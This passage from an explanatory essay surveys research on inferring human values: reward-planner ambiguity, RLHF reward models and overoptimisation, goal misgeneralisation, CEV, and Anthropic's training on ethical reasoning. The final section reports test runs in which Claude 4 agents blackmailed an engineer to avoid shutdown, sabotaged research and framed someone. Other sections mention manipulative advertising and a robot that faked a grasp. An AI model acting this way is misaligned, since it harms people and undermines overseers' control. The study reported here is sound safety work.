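1. Any program that describes a fitting planner and reward can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
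2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that says nothing about what the person wants. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy regardless. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both signs in the second pair.
3. These three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
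4. A reasonable pair has to separate the person's mistakes from their aims, which takes extra information. It is therefore probably more complex.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must classify this effect as a bias, but not the willingness to pay more for better chocolate, a distinction that the policy alone doesn't determine. The pair must also specify how strong the bias is for each product.

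But a complex pair can still be the shortest description of equally complex behaviour. If people pursue aims with limited skill, describing the aims and the limits may be the shortest way to generate what they do. The three pairs in step 2 would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. We still couldn't tell from simplicity whether Leo wants to win or lose, because a program that picks the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this last point for any programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

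Someone who only wants to predict Leo's moves can ignore the difference, as long as they keep each reward paired with its planner. But extrapolating from goals often means keeping the reward and changing the planner, to ask what Leo would do if he had a week for each move or understood chess perfectly. He would then stop falling for traps if he wants to win, but would get better at losing if he wants to lose.

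The difference also matters to anyone who acts on Leo's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward that fits the observed behaviour will be at least half of the worst possible shortfall. An assistant that can influence people has a further problem. It might show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they wanted the product, but the purchases are also consistent with the advertisements having overridden what people wanted.

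### Getting human error wrong

Most methods assume a planner, and Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward misleads. A method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error. One that assumes noisy rationality will still find the best policy if, in every situation, the person's most frequent action is the best one and every action has some chance of occurring. It can therefore tolerate random slips but not systematic mistakes. For example, Leo takes the bait every time and loses his queen, so the method would infer that he wants to lose it.

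The usual methods also offer no guarantee if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong. The bonus of 90 today and the charge of 100 tomorrow cancel out at β = 0.9, but at β = 0.91 they add up to −1. If both are a million times larger, the difference outweighs any ordinary motive. This matters because the standard models assume one constant discount factor, while much psychological research suggests that people discount differently. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about the consequences of actions.

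These are worst cases, and few people are likely to have huge rewards and penalties that happen to cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that better guarantees may be possible if the true reward is probably simple and the method looks for simple rewards. They also cite a 2021 study in which wrong models of human error led to large mistakes about rewards, but more accurate models reduced those mistakes. A forecaster can therefore benefit from improving the model of error even if it will never be exact.

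### Assumptions that could settle it

People judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Almost anyone who watched Leo would say he wants to win and isn't very good at chess. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them, but a programmer could build them into a machine.

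For Leo, it may be enough to assume that people who play chess usually want to win. Other cases are harder because people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

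Leo could also tell us what he wants, and he probably groans when he loses his queen. Formally, words and groans are just more behaviour, and they also fit a pair in which he wants to lose but expresses the opposite. We can reject that pair if we assume that people usually mean what they say about simple aims. This assumption seems modest, but it doesn't settle everything, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

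Another approach is to learn people's biases from tasks where their aims are clear. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them infer what the servers believed about where to aim. Similarly, an analyst could learn how Leo plans from games with a prize for winning, then use this to infer his aims elsewhere. Without the assumption that Leo wants the prize, the reversed pair would fit any number of tasks. The analyst must also assume that Leo's mistakes carry over, though someone who looks one move ahead at chess may plan carefully for retirement. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt to learn a model of human error from data ran into significant practical difficulties.

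Evidence about how people reach their decisions could help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet that Bob has made confidently. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and expect him to win because he seems confident. If we could see that she had calculated the odds from her cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her thinking represented the cards, and brain activity isn't labelled with what it represents.

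There may also be no definite preference to find. If the price someone will pay depends on the digits of their social security number, they may not have had an exact price in mind before anyone asked. Dividing a person into a reward and a planner is then a way of describing them, and several descriptions may be equally good. A forecaster doesn't need to settle on one, and can just check whether the goals inferred from some choices predict others, as they did for the taxi drivers. Someone who wants to help Leo needs more than this check, because the pair of reward and planner in which he wants to lose would pass it too.

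## Extending human judgement to cases nobody has judged

AI companies can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their actions. They show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. Nobody can compare every possible pair of answers, so the companies use these judgements to train a *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, to predict people's preferences about answers nobody has judged. They then train a chatbot to give answers with high scores. The whole method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

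Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 points raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula applies the previous section's model of noisy rationality to two options, so it also goes wrong when people make systematic mistakes. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

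### How optimisation finds the mistakes

A reward model can score typical answers accurately and still be unreliable for picking the best one. Suppose it scores 99.9% of answers correctly but gives the other 0.1% higher scores than any good answer. A program that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will then keep a wrongly scored answer about 63% of the time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how much damage this does. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, called *proxies*, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They could then compare a proxy's score for any answer with the large model's score, which they treated as the true one.

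One way to optimise against a proxy is *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves the answers from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this number, the average true score changes by

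d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score then rises until d = 2, or about 150 answers, where the gain is 1 point. With 60,000 answers the gain is down to 0.66, and at d = 4 it is gone. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watches only the proxy can't tell when to stop. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning led to a similar rise and fall, with ln(d) in place of the second d.

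Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is random error. If the proxy equals the true score plus noise with a quarter of the true score's variance, an answer with a proxy score 1 point above the mean has, on average, a true score 0.8 points above it. With normally distributed scores and noise, this error makes the proxy overrate high-scoring answers but never makes the true score fall. The second cause, to which they mainly attribute the fall, is answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the recorded comparisons, the proxy may give higher scores to longer answers at any length, and optimisation will produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

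*From Approximation to Emergence* calls this "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". As with the car that drifts towards the kerb, the program's own behaviour causes the shift, and the remedy is similar. Developers can collect new judgements on the answers the optimised chatbot now gives, retrain the reward model and continue. By Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd × ln(k) to the final true score. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

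More judgements at the start also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a model in which the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the most anyone can gain from them is to pick the best of those. In the simplest case, where all the compared answers would suit the new question, the gain is at most

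σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The derivation assumes that a comparison provides no information about any other answer, but people train reward models because the models generalise. The square root of ln(M) still fitted the results of an experiment well. Researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model, then tested them on new questions. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln(M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a gain proportional to M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the gain grows slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

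In both studies, an AI system stood in for the human raters, and its preferences defined the true score. Real raters can also be wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. More comparisons by the same raters from the same camera angle would not have corrected this.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

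More recent studies have tested reward models directly on inputs unlike their training data. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered questions from RewardBench, a popular test, in ways that should not affect which answer is better. In the test's maths problems, the correct solution always gave its result in a typeset box, and the wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could reduce reward models' accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A model that simply preferred boxed results would have scored as well on the original problems as one that preferred correct solutions.

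The researchers also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and a paraphrase of it. On a set of difficult chat questions, alterations lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.6 for a model with standard training. The training also helped with typos and other changes it had not included. However, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

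Reward models also transfer imperfectly between sets of human preferences. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one collection of judgements about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others. A small model supplied the labels for a larger one, much as people may one day have to judge systems more capable than themselves. With the simplest training method, the larger model scored 1.0 point below what correct labels could achieve on the collection it had learned from, and 6.4 points below on the others. The small model's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, and the rest would have remained even if every label in the original collection had been correct.

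The collections differ in their questions, answers, raters and instructions, so Le and colleagues can't tell which of these caused the loss. If the raters disagreed about what is helpful, some of the loss reflects concept shift, and no reward model could do well on all the collections at once. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this possibility more directly in *RMGAP*. For each task, they generated four answers in different styles, then wrote versions of the request that made one of the four the right choice. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49% of the time.

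A high score on a standard test is weak evidence of how a reward model will handle new answers. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for the answers on which ten reward models disagreed most and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge them. The best reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases and the worst in 24.9%. The average had to be near 50%, because only one of two models that prefer different answers can agree with the judge. The figures therefore rank the models but don't measure their everyday accuracy. Still, the model that came last had done much better on a standard test. The method is also an efficient way to find cases worth showing to people, because when two reward models fit the same data but disagree on a case, the data didn't settle that case.

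### What people would want if they knew more

A perfect reward model would still reproduce the raters' mistakes, so some researchers have tried to define what people would judge under better conditions. The best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. In the terms of the previous section, someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should keep his reward and correct his planner, rather than just hand him box A.

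Yudkowsky extends this to cases where a person lacks more than a fact. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the wish, so Yudkowsky does not count it as what Fred really wants. He proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

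He names three things that can go wrong with such an extrapolation:

- *Spread* means that it has several possible results. There may be a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* means that a person's wishes conflict. Fred may not want the banana if he gets it, but complain if he doesn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

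All three weaken a wish, but they weaken a wish to bring something about more than a wish to prevent something. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm wish held by 10% of people may outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

The proposal assumes that "what Fred would want if he knew more" has an answer. It does in the case of the boxes, because every way of telling Fred where the diamond is leads him to choose box B. But suppose Fred is going to read two books on ethics, and whichever he reads first will persuade him to reject the other. He would end up with opposite values depending on the order, so having read both books does not settle what he would want if he knew more. The example is invented, but the order of questions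 can change what people say about their values, so the order of arguments might too.

In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures of Fred, after years of education, would probably design different AIs. He would treat such differences as spread and leave the decision open. He also says that people's wishes should determine how the extrapolation works, so Fred could choose which book to read first. But Fred's choice may depend on what he has already read, and he may later approve of having started with whichever book he read first.

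LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea: human values may not converge, and it would be very difficult to carry out. It also says that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the condition that the AI should act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone might agree, for instance, that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips. This condition makes the proposal safer if values diverge, but it may then provide no guidance on the disputed questions people most want answered.

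The result would also be hard to check. Anyone can test the extrapolation about the diamond by opening the boxes and asking Fred. But every human judgement on record comes from someone with limited knowledge, so no dataset could include the judgement of a person who knows everything an AI knows. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too quick to interfere. He argues that different precautions apply to a powerful AI, which could do great harm by granting a wish literally.

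### A definition by hypothetical deliberation

In 2012, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more explicit procedure as a form of *indirect normativity*, a general term for specifying a way to find the right values instead of listing them. It has roughly three steps:

1. Collect detailed data about one person, perhaps including brain scans, and define the person mathematically as what the simplest programs that fit these data would do.
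2. Imagine that person in a simulated room with an enormous amount of time and computing power. They may study, run simulations of other people and consult them. In the end they write down what the AI should aim for.
3. Tell the AI to pursue whatever the person would write.

The AI would reason about the simulation's likely outcome without anyone having to run it, much as a mathematician can show that a number is even without calculating all its digits. It could also be confident early on that the deliberation would not end in favour of something like killing everyone, and act on that while still uncertain about the rest.

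Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, this one has a single result by definition, but only because the designer has chosen one person, one room and one set of instructions. A different person, or the same person on a different day, might reach a different conclusion, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one conclusion over the other.

The main difficulty is in the first step. The data show how the person acts in ordinary surroundings, but the deliberation may last for thousands of simulated years. A program could match the person throughout the record and behave differently afterwards, which is the quus problem again. An error that would be harmless in a forecast for next week could also grow over such a long period, as small deviations do when a program imitates a driver. Christiano himself later argued that a preference for simple programs might not protect against this, because some short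 programs could describe whole worlds whose inhabitants deliberately reproduce the data so that they can later influence predictions that matter. Even an accurate copy of the person might become obsessed or odd after a thousand years in a room, and nobody has observed what people do in that situation.

### Running right or reaching the coin

Another approach is to keep human judgement as it is and detect when the existing judgements no longer settle a question. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes programs trained on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the programs still avoided the obstacles skilfully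 but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In every training level, running to the right end and reaching the coin had led to the same reward. The programs had become good at the game, so their mistake was harder to notice than incompetence would have been. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the mistake less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to make programs go for coins anywhere in the level. A little variation can therefore remove the ambiguity about which goal is being rewarded, but the designers first have to realise that the coin's position might matter.

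Stuart Armstrong has proposed *concept extrapolation* for cases that the designers did not foresee. The program keeps several readings of its training data, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the right end". As long as they lead to the same action, it need not choose between them. In a level with the coin in the middle, they lead to different actions, and the program can ask a human which reading was meant. A single answer could be enough for all later levels. The cautious driving program also asks the driver only when its models disagree, but those models concern the driver's next action rather than the aim.

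*CoinRun* (2023) reports a test of an algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues built on this idea. Like the earlier programs, theirs trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then continued training on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there. It learned to pursue the coin, whereas an ordinary program with the same training did not.

This result is useful, but it can't show that the program worked out what its designers wanted. If they had wanted it to run to the right, it would have received the same data and still pursued the coin. The new levels could reveal that the two interpretations differ, but something in the algorithm or the game must have favoured the coin. Asking a human replaces that bias with evidence, so the question is an important part of the proposal.

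The main objection is that the right reading has to be among the program's candidates. The training levels also fit "reach the object next to the wall" and "reach the coin unless a monster is behind it", and a program can't query people about every rule that fits. It needs an inductive bias to select a few readings, and people may care about a distinction that none of them captures. The human must also know the answer. Almost anyone can say whether the coin was the point of a video game, but in a situation unlike anything people have faced, the person asked may have no settled view, or may answer differently depending on how the question is worded.

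### Teaching reasons as well as examples

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps a language model behave well in new situations. They started from a failure in tests set in fictional scenarios, where Claude 4 models acting as independent agents sometimes did serious harm to achieve their goals, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

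The researchers concluded that the main cause was missing training data. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model could not use software tools or act on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to rely on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

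The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model had behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In another version, the responses also discussed the model's values and why it should not take the harmful option. In a third dataset, a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

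| Additional training data | Tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

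The advice data worked as well as a dataset about 28 times its size that resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice data also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on plain examples of good behaviour in such dilemmas improved the test results but did not reduce bad behaviour in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

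The researchers also tried using the reward model that Anthropic was then using for human feedback to choose good training examples. This worked even worse than selecting for good behaviour alone. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude, was a poor judge of behaviour in this unfamiliar setting.

The last row of the table shows that including reasons in the training data was not enough for good behaviour to generalise. To produce the advice data, Claude first wrote an answer and then revised it to match the relevant part of the constitution. When the model was trained on the unrevised answers, it behaved almost as badly as before, even though those answers were also examples of ethical advice. The revised answers may have given better reasons, but they may also have differed in tone, detail or consistency. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why several of their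 methods work.

Researchers reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% without training it on any examples of its own conduct in conversation. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of which targeted the tests. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. One explanation is that the documents changed how the model represents the character it plays, which then affected its behaviour in many kinds of situation at once.

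A reason is also finite text, though, and could be read in more than one way. "Blackmail is wrong because it uses private information to coerce someone" leaves open whether the model may coerce someone by other means. A model can also learn to write good reasons without acting on them. The tests provide some evidence against that, because they measured the models' actions as well as their writing. But they covered a limited number of fictional scenarios, and the researchers acknowledge that the models might still cause harm in other situations.

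Kutasov and colleagues also set out to describe methods that had generalised surprisingly well, so their results don't show how often such training succeeds. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods to every new Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. But the researchers warn that the methods may work less well on more capable models or on other companies' models.
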